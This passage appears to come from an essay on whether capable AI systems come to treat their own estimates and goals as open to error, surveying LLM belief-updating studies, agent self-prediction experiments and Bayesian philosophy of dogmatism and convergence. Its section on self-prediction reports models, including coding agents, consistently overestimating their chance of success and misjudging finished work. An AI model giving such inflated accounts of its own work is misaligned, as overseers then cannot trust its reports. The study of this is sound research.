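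Small errors explain some of this. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of flips, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 flips is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Falck and colleagues kept most of their sequences short to allow for this. On coin flips, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3. This is harder to explain, but Falck and colleagues suspect the extra training that teaches models to follow instructions. These are old models, but their ranking is the reverse of what premise 3 predicts.

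The best evidence for premise 3 comes from models without that extra training. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's probabilities shift when a sentence of evidence is added to its prompt. For example, they compared the probabilities that "My favourite author is" would be followed by "Jane Austen" and by "William Shakespeare", then compared them again after adding that the speaker prefers "reading social observers". By Bayes' theorem, the odds of Austen against Shakespeare should be multiplied by the probability the model gives to an Austen fan saying this, divided by the probability it gives to a Shakespeare fan saying it.

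Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the change that Bayes' theorem requires and the change that actually occurred rose with model size in all five families of models, apart from one pair of GPT-2 models. Its highest value was 0.74. With this correlation taken as each model's score, the scores had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. Models with higher scores also did better on four of six common tests of ability.

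Despite the high correlation, every model changed its odds too little. In Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the logarithm of the odds changed on average by 0.48 times as much as it should have. A doctor who updated like this would raise her credence in type A from 0.4 to 0.58 after her positive test, instead of to 0.75. Imran and colleagues don't know why the models under-update, and they tested no model with more than 14.8 billion parameters. They also note that the probability of a phrase may be a poor guide to the beliefs a model would act on.

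Larger models trained to follow instructions can update too much. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time. A Bayesian who initially treats every possible bias as equally likely and sees 75 heads in 100 flips should give the next head a probability of 76/102, or about 0.75. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones distinguished more clearly between coins but often went too far toward 0 or 1. Greater size therefore did not simply bring models closer to the Bayesian answer. The comparison with Imran and colleagues is loose because the models and tasks are different.

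The larger models in *BayesBench* were also better at inferring a film viewer's type from a series of ratings, but this didn't reliably help them predict how that viewer would rate another film. In a test of medical judgment, models that talked with a simulated patient assessed the urgency of the case less well than models that only read the same evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies Imran and colleagues' measure to games with hidden information and finds that models update in a roughly Bayesian way at first, but less so as the interaction goes on.

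### Reasoning that hardens a first opinion

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, asked whether this reasoning changes a model's mind in a predictable direction. They had another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rate how strongly it supported a claim at each stage. They then fitted the line

change in belief = *M* × prior belief + constant,

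and called the slope *M* the martingale score. For a Bayesian it should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. With a score of 0.1, two beliefs that start at 0.2 and 0.8 move 0.06 further apart after one step of reasoning. If the gap kept growing by 10% per step, it would reach 0.97 after five steps. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average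 only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072. But when two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

A positive score is not conclusive evidence that a model isn't Bayesian. The martingale property concerns how an agent expects its beliefs to change, whereas He and colleagues measured how beliefs did change over many questions. Suppose a forecaster says 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time, and 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time. Even if she conditionalizes perfectly, evidence will usually push her further the way she already leans, because her priors were too close to 50%. The models' opening statements could have the same fault, or the model that rated them could have judged them more tentative than they were.

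That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because entrenchment went with worse forecasts. The combinations with larger martingale scores, positive or negative, tended to have worse Brier scores. Always answering 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. When they reasoned step by step, models with a martingale score near zero did slightly better than this, and models with a score of about 0.04 did worse. So some of the confidence that the models gained by reasoning was unjustified.

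### Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models a problem much like the one a value learner faces. A simulated customer chooses among three flights that differ in price, length, departure time and number of stops. The model recommends one, sees which flight the customer wanted, and tries again with three new flights, for five rounds. There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so an ordinary program can start with equal credence in each and update exactly by Bayes' rule. The table shows how often each participant picked the right flight. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

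| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 45% | 58% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37% | 37% |
| The same Gemma, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| The same Gemma, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

The larger Llama learned from the customer's choices and the smaller one hardly did, which gives some support to premise 3. But after five rounds, the larger model was only as accurate as the Bayesian program was after one. Neither asking models to reason step by step nor giving them thirty rounds produced a meaningful improvement.

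Training helped a great deal. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma to imitate conversations in which the Bayesian program made the recommendations. These conversations contain many wrong answers, especially in the early rounds, when the program has little information about the customer. Gemma still learned more from them than from conversations in which every recommendation was right, probably because the program's guesses reflect the evidence so far, while the right answer may depend on preferences the customer has not yet revealed. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and at a more realistic shopping task that they had not been trained on.

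A model could imitate a Bayesian's choices without having anything like a Bayesian's beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers and roughly chance for the original. They could work out approximately what the first version believed about the customer from the activity in its middle layers. Altering this activity to insert a different belief changed its recommendations to some extent. They also inserted beliefs from this version into the one trained on correct answers, which then agreed with the program more often, though still less often than the version the beliefs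 came from.

When the system disagreed with the Bayesian program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and only 17% to the program's last choice. The theorems about world models left open whether an agent uses the model that an observer can recover from its choices. These results are direct evidence that one system partly does.

These results count against the idea that ordinary training automatically teaches such models Bayesian updating, but they also show that the models can learn it from a good teacher. Qiu and colleagues could build a perfect teacher only because the problem was tiny. Nobody can list every set of preferences a real customer might have, let alone every hypothesis about the world. A developer who wanted a generally Bayesian system would have to use an approximate teacher, or hope that training on small problems carries over to large ones,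 as it carried over from flights to hotels.

### Can a model predict its own success?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the GPT, Llama and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming problems before trying it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. The optimizer's curse can't explain this, because the overestimate is averaged over every problem, not just those a model picked. Most models distinguished easier problems from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

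In another experiment, the models were offered nine contracts, one at a time. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the problem and lost $1 if it failed. It could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The problems were chosen so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half the contracts and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. After the ninth contract, all the models still expected to succeed more than half the time.

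A Bayesian might do the same. Suppose she expects to solve 80% of problems, about as firmly as if she had already solved eight out of ten. After four successes and four failures, her estimate falls to (8 + 4)/(10 + 8), or 67%. For those eight results to lower it by only one point, her initial expectation would have to be as firm as if it rested on 232 problems. Eight results are too few to show that a model ignores evidence about itself, but a model whose estimate hardly moves must have started with a very firm opinion or be failing to learn.

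Barkan and colleagues also found that the models accepted contracts roughly as a somewhat risk-averse expected utility maximizer with the same estimates would, but those estimates were too high. The models resemble the doctor who chooses correctly between treatments on the basis of inflated scores for operations. Correcting the estimates of such an agent would help it much more than improving its decision rule.

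More capable models have the same problem on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, each of which required changes to several files. They then asked other copies of each model to estimate its chance of success at three points during the work and again at the end.

| | Tasks solved | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work |
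|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

A well-calibrated Bayesian's estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex would average 35% at every stage. As she saw more of the work, she would raise her estimate for some tasks and lower it for others, but these changes would cancel out. By contrast, the models' estimates fall during the work and jump when a copy of the model sees a finished solution. Claude's confidence dropped on 97% of tasks, and the drop was nearly as large on tasks it failed as on tasks it solved. Estimates that drop this regularly fail both tests, because anyone who had watched a few tasks could predict the next drop.

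A copy of the model that reviewed the finished work was no better at telling successes from failures than a copy that had seen only the task. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.62 on discrimination from the task alone and 0.58 after reviewing the work, while Claude scored 0.64 and 0.55. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

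When the reviewers were asked to look for bugs before giving an estimate, Claude and Gemini seemed to lower their confidence more on failed tasks than on successful ones, as a useful doubt should. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence on both by about the same amount. An ordinary statistical correction, fitted to the model's original estimates, left an average gap of 0.01 between confidence and success, compared with 0.30 after the search for bugs. Like the hospital's rule to halve every estimate, this correction comes from outside the model. It can't make the model better at telling its successes from its failures, and when a model can barely do that, good calibration mostly means giving an estimate close to 35% every time.

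Developers can also train for self-prediction directly. An agent that learns by trial and error produces a record of which attempts succeeded. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses this record to train an agent's stated confidence, and reports that even a weak agent's confidence can become a reliable early sign of whether it will succeed. As with the flights, the skill appears when the training rewards it. Premise 3 would need the stronger claim that agents acquire the skill simply by becoming capable. Among the models Barkan and colleagues tested, only the Claude family showed that pattern.

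### Consistent preferences and doubts about goals

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that language models develop coherent systems of values in training. According to Imran and colleagues, Mazeika's team found that larger models are less likely to have circular preferences like the farmer's among her horses. Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign that the models' preferences are complete.

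This would be good evidence that models are becoming more like expected utility maximizers, but not that they doubt their goals. The steel producer has perfectly consistent preferences and no doubts. Consistent preferences are also compatible with doubt, since the doctor who averaged two utility functions made the same choices as her colleague who was certain of the average, as long as neither could learn more. A model's choices between pairs of outcomes therefore can't show whether it is uncertain about its goal. To find out, researchers would have to give it evidence about its goal and see whether its choices change by the right amount.

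The flight experiments come closest to testing uncertainty about goals, since the models had to learn what a customer wanted. But the models were trained to match the customer's choice, and no round of the experiment gave them a reason to question that aim. In the programming studies, too, the question is whether a model will complete its task, not whether the task is worth completing.

Carey's example of the machine with a possible sign error suggests a more direct test. Researchers could tell a model that one in ten of its instructions contains a mistake, and how often users object when there is a mistake and when there isn't. A user would then object to what the model is doing. With the figures used earlier, the model's credence that its instructions are wrong should rise from 0.1 to 0.92, and it should stop. Researchers could easily measure calibration because they would know which instructions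 they had altered. But a model could do perfectly on this test and still never doubt that it should do what its instructors intended.

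## Can a Bayesian agent be dogmatic?

Premise 4 of the case for Bayesian self-uncertainty is that an agent is dogmatic if it doesn't treat its own estimates and goals as open to error. Bayesian updating doesn't always prevent this dogmatism, though it is supposed to. The graduate student who was certain that he was among the best economists in the world followed Bayes' rule exactly when he failed his exams, and he learned nothing from them. He could easily have avoided this mistake by starting with a credence slightly below 1. But a Bayesian who avoids it can still make herself unresponsive to evidence in other ways, and some philosophers think that every Bayesian has to be overconfident about herself in at least one respect.

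### Three uses of the word

The student's kind of dogmatism is a credence of 0 or 1. Suppose a doctor is 0.999 confident that her estimates are accurate, and then finds records that are 1,000 times as likely if they are not. By Bayes' theorem her new credence is

(0.999 × 0.001) / (0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 1) = 0.4997.

The table shows what the same records do to other starting points.

| Credence before | Credence after |
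|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.999 | 0.4997 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 |

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people never to give a credence of 0 or 1 to anything except the truths and falsehoods of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken." Lindley would keep a credence of perhaps one in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, because someone with a credence of 0 would not change their mind even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese. Dearnaley's condition that an AI must never assign a prior of 0 or 1 is the same rule. A stricter version drops the exception for logic. It would allow for the student who doubts that 17 × 24 is 408, but it conflicts with the usual laws of probability.

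Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about a second kind of dogmatism, which Gilbert Harman discussed in print in 1973. Suppose the doctor knows that a tumour is type A. Any evidence that it is type B must be misleading, because it supports something false. She doesn't want to be misled, so it seems she should decide now to ignore all such evidence. Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge, and most philosophers accept some form of this answer. When a test comes back negative, the doctor may no longer know that the tumour is type A, and she then has no reason to ignore the test.

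The case is less puzzling in terms of credences. Suppose the doctor's credence in type A is 0.95, and the test gives a negative result for 10% of type A tumours and 80% of type B tumours. A negative result would lower her credence to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.04), or about 0.70. She is right to expect that a negative result would probably be misleading, but it should still make her considerably less sure.

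Epistemologists also use "dogmatism" for a theory of perception, defended by James Pryor, that has nothing to do with stubbornness. On this theory, seeing what looks like a hand gives you a reason to believe there is a hand in front of you, even if you have no independent reason to rule out a perfect fake. Roger White objects that a perfect fake would be certain to look like a hand, so by Bayes' theorem the experience can't lower your credence that it is a fake. Your reason for rejecting that possibility must therefore come from somewhere else.

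### When Bayesians come to agree

Cromwell's rule restricts a Bayesian's credences, but it leaves her free to choose almost any prior. The usual defence of this freedom is that the choice stops mattering as evidence accumulates. Suppose three doctors have credences of 0.5, 0.01 and 0 that a surgeon overestimates how well his operations go. They look at ten independent batches of his records, each of which is three times as likely if he does as if he doesn't. Together the batches are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely. The first doctor's credence rises to 0.99998 and the second's to 0.998, but the third's stays at 0.

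Joseph Doob proved a general theorem of this kind in 1949. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) reduces its conditions to two. The truth must be in the support of the prior, meaning that the agent gives some credence to every range of hypotheses around it. For example, someone who thinks every bias of a coin equally likely gives a credence of 0 to a bias of exactly 0.3, but 0.02 to a bias between 0.29 and 0.31, and that is enough. The evidence must also be rich enough for some method to find the truth. If you see only the results of the tosses, you can learn the coin's bias but not whether it is a nickel or a dime.

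In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about two agents. If each gives some probability to everything the other considers possible, and they conditionalize on the same observations, then even if they begin with very different opinions, both are certain that their forecasts of all future observations will eventually agree. But the theorem doesn't apply to the doctor with a credence of 0, and agreement between the other two doesn't prove that either is right.

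Both theorems' guarantees hold "with probability 1" under the agent's own prior. Doob's theorem therefore shows only that a Bayesian is certain she will find the truth, which doesn't guarantee that she will.

### Evidence that leads away from the truth

David Freedman showed in 1963 that when a process has finitely many possible outcomes, as a coin or a die does, a Bayesian will converge on the true chances with probability 1 exactly when they are in the support of her prior. He also showed that when there are infinitely many outcomes, she can fail to converge even if the true chances are in the support.

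Suppose that each patient on a ward has a one-half chance of going home each day. A researcher gives a credence of 0.5 to the false hypothesis that the daily chance is one third. She divides the other 0.5 among hypotheses, one for each whole number *k*, on which the chance is one half but nobody stays longer than *k* days. These hypotheses get arbitrarily close to the truth as *k* grows, so the truth is in the support of her prior. But her credence in them falls extremely fast, in proportion to 10 to the power −4ᵏ.

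After 1,000 patients, the lengths of stay typically favour the surviving nearly true hypotheses over the false one by about 10⁵¹ to 1. But by then somebody has usually stayed for ten days or more, which refutes every hypothesis that limits stays to less than ten days. Her prior credence in the remaining nearly true hypotheses combined was below 10 to the power −1,000,000, so she is now practically certain of the false hypothesis that the daily chance is one third. More patients only make this worse, because longer stays keep refuting the best hypotheses she has left.

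No sensible person would choose this prior, and the agent could have avoided the problem by giving some credence to the exact truth. But when a process has infinitely many outcomes, there are too many possible sets of chances for her to give each one a credence above 0. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reports Freedman's proof that most priors, in a precise mathematical sense, fail to converge for most truths in such problems, even when they spread some credence everywhere. Some priors always converge, but a Bayesian has to choose them deliberately.

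Persi Diaconis and Freedman returned to the subject in 1986 and concluded that arbitrary details of the prior matter in problems with many unknown quantities. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, count this among the main practical weaknesses of Bayesian methods. People write down priors that only roughly match their beliefs, often choosing a formula because it is easy to work with, and a detail that seemed harmless can change the conclusion.

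The agent's prior may also leave out the true hypothesis. Statisticians call this misspecification, and Gelman and Shalizi say that it is the normal situation in social science. As the data accumulate, the agent's credence moves to whichever of her false hypotheses gives the data the highest probability in the long run. That hypothesis may be nearly right or badly wrong about what she wants to know.

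Robert Berk showed in 1966 that her credence may never settle on one hypothesis, but can move back and forth forever between two false ones that fit equally well. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the hypotheses that its chance of heads is 1/4 or 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 80, so the odds will be around 10³⁸ to 1 for one of the hypotheses. If she keeps tossing, the favoured hypothesis will keep switching, and she will be practically certain of each falsehood in turn.

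Misspecification can affect beliefs about oneself too. Suppose a doctor's estimates are 20 points too high for rare operations and 20 points too low for common ones, and she does both equally often. She considers only two hypotheses, that all her estimates are 20 points too high and that they have no systematic error. As her cases accumulate, she becomes practically certain of the second. Every estimate is still off by 20 points, even though she updated correctly on the evidence about her own bias.

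### An agent that never experiments

A natural response is to give the agent a prior that leaves nothing out. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has such a prior, which gives positive credence to every environment that a computer program could simulate. AIXI updates by conditionalization and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, since its calculations would never finish, but some researchers have treated it as an ideal of intelligence.

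In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that even this agent can be dogmatic. For any policy a computer could follow, however foolish, they construct a "dogmatic prior" under which the agent sticks to that policy because it expects a reward of 0 forever if it ever does anything else.

The construction mixes two hypotheses. The first is an ordinary broad prior over environments. The second makes the same predictions as long as the agent obeys the policy, but predicts that the first deviation will send the agent to hell. The agent's initial credence is ε/(1 + ε) in the first hypothesis and 1/(1 + ε) in the second, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, its initial credence in the second is about 0.99.

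Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if the agent deviates, it expects at most 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. It will therefore obey the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it obeys, both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so its credence in hell stays at 0.99. This happens even though the agent conditionalizes perfectly and follows Cromwell's rule by giving every computable environment a credence above 0.

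*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to other sets of environments. Its prior pairs each environment with a second one that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but punishes any departure from it. The prior gives the second environment much more credence than the first.

It matters whether the punishment is permanent. Suppose a doctor is 0.99 confident that departing from the hospital's protocol would give a patient a score of 0, when the protocol reliably gives 60. If she is wrong, the alternative would give 90. Trying it on one patient has an expected loss of 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 points, but it also has a 0.01 chance of gaining 30 points for that patient and every later one. With more than 198 patients to treat, she does better on average by trying it once. If she believed that a single departure would give every later patient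 a 0 too, having more patients would give her no more reason to experiment.

This problem doesn't arise for an agent that only makes predictions. If it forecasts a computable sequence of digits using any prior as broad as AIXI's, the number of mistakes it will make has a fixed limit, because the digits arrive whatever it believes. But an agent that acts chooses part of its own evidence, so if it expects disaster from testing its estimates, it won't test them and will never find out that they were wrong.

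Leike and Hutter say that extra exploration can reduce the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent with a credence of 0.01 that there is no hell would then act as if there were none about 1% of the time, and would soon learn whether it was right. The agent still updates by conditionalization, but it no longer takes the action with the highest expected utility. It accepts what it believes is a 99% risk of eternal punishment to find out whether there is a hell, and in a world with irreversible disasters, it would be better to act as the dogmatic agent does.

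### Certain of one's own success

A Bayesian with a better prior or a bolder policy would avoid the problems described so far, but Philip Dawid proved a theorem in 1982 that applies to every Bayesian. Suppose that each day a forecaster announces her credence that it will snow. A rival separates the days on which she says 0.5 or more from the days on which she says less, and checks whether her forecasts in each group match how often it snowed. Dawid's theorem implies that before she starts, she must be certain that she will pass this test in the long run. She must be equally certain of passing any similar test that a computer could run using only her forecasts and the past weather.

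This follows from the martingale property. Given everything she has seen so far, she expects the difference between tomorrow's weather (1 for snow, 0 for none) and her forecast to average zero. She therefore expects these differences to cancel out over any long series of days that her rival picks without looking ahead.

But no forecaster passes the test for every possible sequence of weather. An enemy who controlled the weather could make it snow on every day when her forecast for snow was below 0.5 and on no other day. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) shows that failure is typical in the sense mathematicians use for members of an infinite collection. A game illustrates this sense. Two players take turns adding a block of days to the weather record, forever. The first wants the forecaster to be calibrated, and the second wants her to fail. The second player can always win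 by making the weather contradict her forecasts, on every turn, until her average error on one kind of day is above 0.25. Yet the forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated, an outcome the second player can always prevent.

Dawid's theorem still allows a good deal of self-doubt. The doctor can believe that her first estimates run high and correct them. She can also accept that she might do badly for a while. If she gives each of fifty operations an independent 0.8 chance of success, she thinks there is about an 11% chance that no more than 36 will succeed. But she can't doubt that the credences she has after allowing for all her known faults will be calibrated in the long run.

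In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot makes a similar complaint about reaching the truth. An agent sees the digits of an endless string of 0s and 1s one by one and wants to know whether they will eventually all be zeros. Suppose she has credence 0.5 that the digits are random forever and 0.5 that at some point they become zeros forever. If they do, she thinks there is a one-half chance that the zeros begin at once, a one-quarter chance that they begin after one random digit, one-eighth after two, and so on.

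If the tenth digit is a 1 and eleven zeros follow, her credence that the zeros are permanent rises to 0.57. After twenty zeros it is 0.999, and a single 1 then brings it back almost to 0. So someone could show her zeros until her credence passes 0.5, then a 1, then more zeros, and so on forever. The zeros would never be permanent, but she would keep changing her mind about whether they were. She gives the set of all such sequences a probability of zero.

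Belot proves that any agent who never makes up her mind for good on this question, whatever finite evidence she sees, will fail on typical sequences. An agent who does make up her mind will be wrong about some of the sequences that are still possible. Non-Bayesian methods can't solve the problem either. Belot objects that a Bayesian must be certain she will succeed, even when she knows how many sequences would defeat her. If she studies the weak points of her prior and concludes that there is some chance she will face one of those sequences, she is incoherent. He thinks this makes a kind of arrogance a requirement of rationality.

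### Can a Bayesian be more modest?

Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Belot's argument works only against Bayesians who accept countable additivity, which extends probabilism's rule for adding the credences of incompatible propositions to infinite lists of such propositions. Some Bayesians, including de Finetti, reject countable additivity because they want to allow, for instance, a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every ticket has a probability of 0 and yet some ticket is sure to win. Elga shows that Bayesians who reject it can doubt that they will reach the truth. Huttegger notes in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that, in an extreme case, they can even be certain that they won't.

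This frees the Bayesian from Belot's charge, but she can no longer rely on the usual convergence theorems, because they depend on countable additivity. In 2021 Michael Nielsen published an exact account of when a strong form of convergence survives without it. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, prove that his main theorem is false. In their counterexample, which meets both of Nielsen's conditions, the agent is still certain to approach the truth about every question. But she can't find a single set of cases, with probability as close to 1 as she likes, in which she is sure to reach each level of accuracy by a fixed time for that level. They also show that some agents who reject countable additivity do get the strong form of convergence. So an agent who gives up countable additivity for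 the sake of modesty doesn't necessarily lose all her guarantees, but nobody yet has a complete account of which ones she keeps.

Huttegger keeps countable additivity and questions whether Belot's infinite sequences matter, since nobody will ever see a whole one. If the agent's prior gives positive probability to every finite string, then any sequence on which she fails matches, for as many terms as you like, a sequence on which she succeeds. No amount of observation could tell her which kind she is in. He concludes that a theory of learning should ignore such differences. He uses a mathematical framework from Andrey Kolmogorov that treats two events as the same if they differ only by an event of probability zero. Convergence has no exceptions in this framework.

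He admits that this may look like hiding the failures deeper. It does look that way, because the framework removes whatever the agent's own prior gives a probability of zero, which is exactly what Belot complained about. Huttegger's point about finite evidence is stronger, but it also makes success in the infinite long run less reassuring, since a doctor who will see a few thousand patients wants to know how wrong she may be about them.

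He also doubts that the open-mindedness in Belot's argument is always a virtue. Suppose you think a coin's chance of heads is some fixed fraction, possibly 0 or 1. After seeing one head and one tail, you will be certain that the results won't become all heads or all tails forever. You have made up your mind for good after two tosses, and that seems fine. Nor can anyone be open-minded, in Belot's sense, about everything. There are more infinite sequences than an agent can give positive credences to, and once her credence in one of them is 0, it stays there.

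Brian Weatherson instead concludes that modesty requires imprecise credences, which are ranges rather than single numbers. An agent with such credences gives up one of the assumptions behind Cox's theorem. Elga's and Weatherson's replies both allow an agent fuller self-doubt, but only if it departs from the most familiar form of Bayesianism.

### Leaving room for the unexpected

One remedy within that form is a hierarchical model, in which the agent is also uncertain about her prior and revises it in light of evidence. The doctor who began with a credence of 0.01 that she overestimates operations hardly changed her mind when she saw her old cases. Suppose instead that she has a credence of 0.8 that 1% of doctors overestimate operations and 0.2 that half of them do. She then learns that four of ten colleagues overestimate them, which is about 100,000 times as likely if half of all doctors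 do than if only 1% do. Her credence that she overestimates them herself rises to about 0.5 before she looks at any of her old cases, which then raise it to 0.75.

Her hierarchical model only moves the problem up a level, because it is still one large prior built from hypotheses she had thought of. If it never occurred to her that doctors might overestimate rare operations and underestimate common ones, no amount of evidence about colleagues will give her the idea.

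To allow for that, she could reserve some credence for "something else". Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a theory of this kind, called open-minded Bayesianism. Suppose the doctor has a credence of 0.95 that a tumour is one of the types she knows and 0.05 that it is some other type. If a colleague then describes a type C, she can give it some of that 0.05 without claiming that she had considered it all along.

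Nobody knows what "something else" predicts, so her update depends on a guess. Suppose a scan shows a pattern that appears in only one in 1,000 tumours of the known types. If she guesses that half of all unknown tumours would show it, her credence in an unknown type rises from 0.05 to 0.96. If she guesses 1%, it rises to 0.34. Gelman and Shalizi reject the catch-all hypothesis for this reason, and add that even if someone could calculate what it predicts, it can have a large effect on the other conclusions. She also can't use Bayes' rule to work out how much of the 0.05 to give to type C, because she had no credence in type C to update.

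### Checking the model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi distinguish the statistician from the "Bayesian agent", an imaginary reasoner (or a piece of software) that has a fixed list of hypotheses, is certain that one of them is exactly true, and learns only by conditionalization. They recommend that the statistician use this agent to work out the consequences of assumptions she doesn't believe, and then check whether its conclusions resemble the data.

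The statistician uses a posterior predictive check to test the model. She draws simulated data from the fitted model many times and sees whether the real data would be unusual among them. Suppose an agent assumes that a machine produces independent heads and tails with some fixed chance of heads. It sees 100 results that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. Fifty are heads, so the agent concludes with some confidence that the chance of heads is close to 0.5, and nothing in the posterior suggests a problem. But simulated runs of 100 results switch between heads and tails about 50 times, and rarely more than 60. The real results switched 99 times, so the statistician can see that the model is wrong even if she hasn't thought of a better one.

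Their main example comes from research on American voters. Gelman and his co-authors began with a model in which richer people were more likely to vote Republican by the same amount in every state, though some states were more Republican overall. When they plotted the survey results against the model, it didn't fit, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They found that the gap in voting between rich and poor was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, this model failed new checks too, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

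The same method would help the doctor who overestimates rare operations and underestimates common ones. Her model assumes that her errors are random noise around zero. If she plotted them against how common each operation was, she would see two groups. She would then have a new hypothesis to add and could go back to updating by Bayes' rule.

Bruinsma and colleagues say that this view relieved their worry about badly chosen priors. They also warn against "double-dipping", or using the same data to choose a model and then to confirm it. A statistician who revises her model until it passes every check has some reason to expect it to do worse on new data, much as the hospital should expect of its best-looking treatment. Bruinsma and colleagues add that checking is necessary anyway, because real systems can only approximate Bayesian calculations. Approximations may understate the agent's uncertainty,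 and the proofs about ideal Bayesians don't cover them.

A check can also miss a fault, because the statistician has to choose which features of the data to compare. If she had counted only heads, the alternating machine would have passed. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that his philosophy is underdeveloped. There is no general rule for when a misfit is bad enough to abandon a model, or for what to replace it with.

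Gelman and Shalizi call this checking non-Bayesian. When the statistician rejects the model of the machine, she isn't conditionalizing, because the model assigned no probability to its own failure and she has no rival model to move her credence to. For an AI system to correct itself in this way, some part of it has to treat the prior as an assumption that the data can discredit, as the statistician treats her model.

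## Can an agent correct itself without being Bayesian?

Gelman and Shalizi's statistician corrects herself by stepping outside her model and checking it against the data, but she has to decide which features to check. Other methods use a fixed procedure to respond to evidence of error, without conditionalizing a single prior. If one of them works, an agent can lack Bayesian self-uncertainty without being dogmatic.

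In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Bayesianism into five claims: propositions are either true or false; an ideal reasoner has a credence in each one; these credences are subjective; they obey the probability laws at every moment; and they change only by Bayes' rule. Each alternative to Bayesianism gives up at least one of these claims.

### Evidence that the agent can take back

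Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism gives up the claim about Bayes' rule. Jeffrey thought that experience rarely makes anything certain. When an experience changes an agent's credence in E without settling it, his rule for the new credence in H is

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) × P_new(E) + P_old(H | not-E) × P_new(not-E).

The doctor with the smudged report used this rule when she became 0.8 confident of a positive result, which raised her credence in type A from 0.40 to about 0.62. Suppose she now takes the report to the window, and her credence in a positive result falls to 0.3. Her credence in type A becomes 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.077, or about 0.28. If her credence in a positive result returns to 0.48, its value before she saw the report, her credence in type A returns to 0.40.

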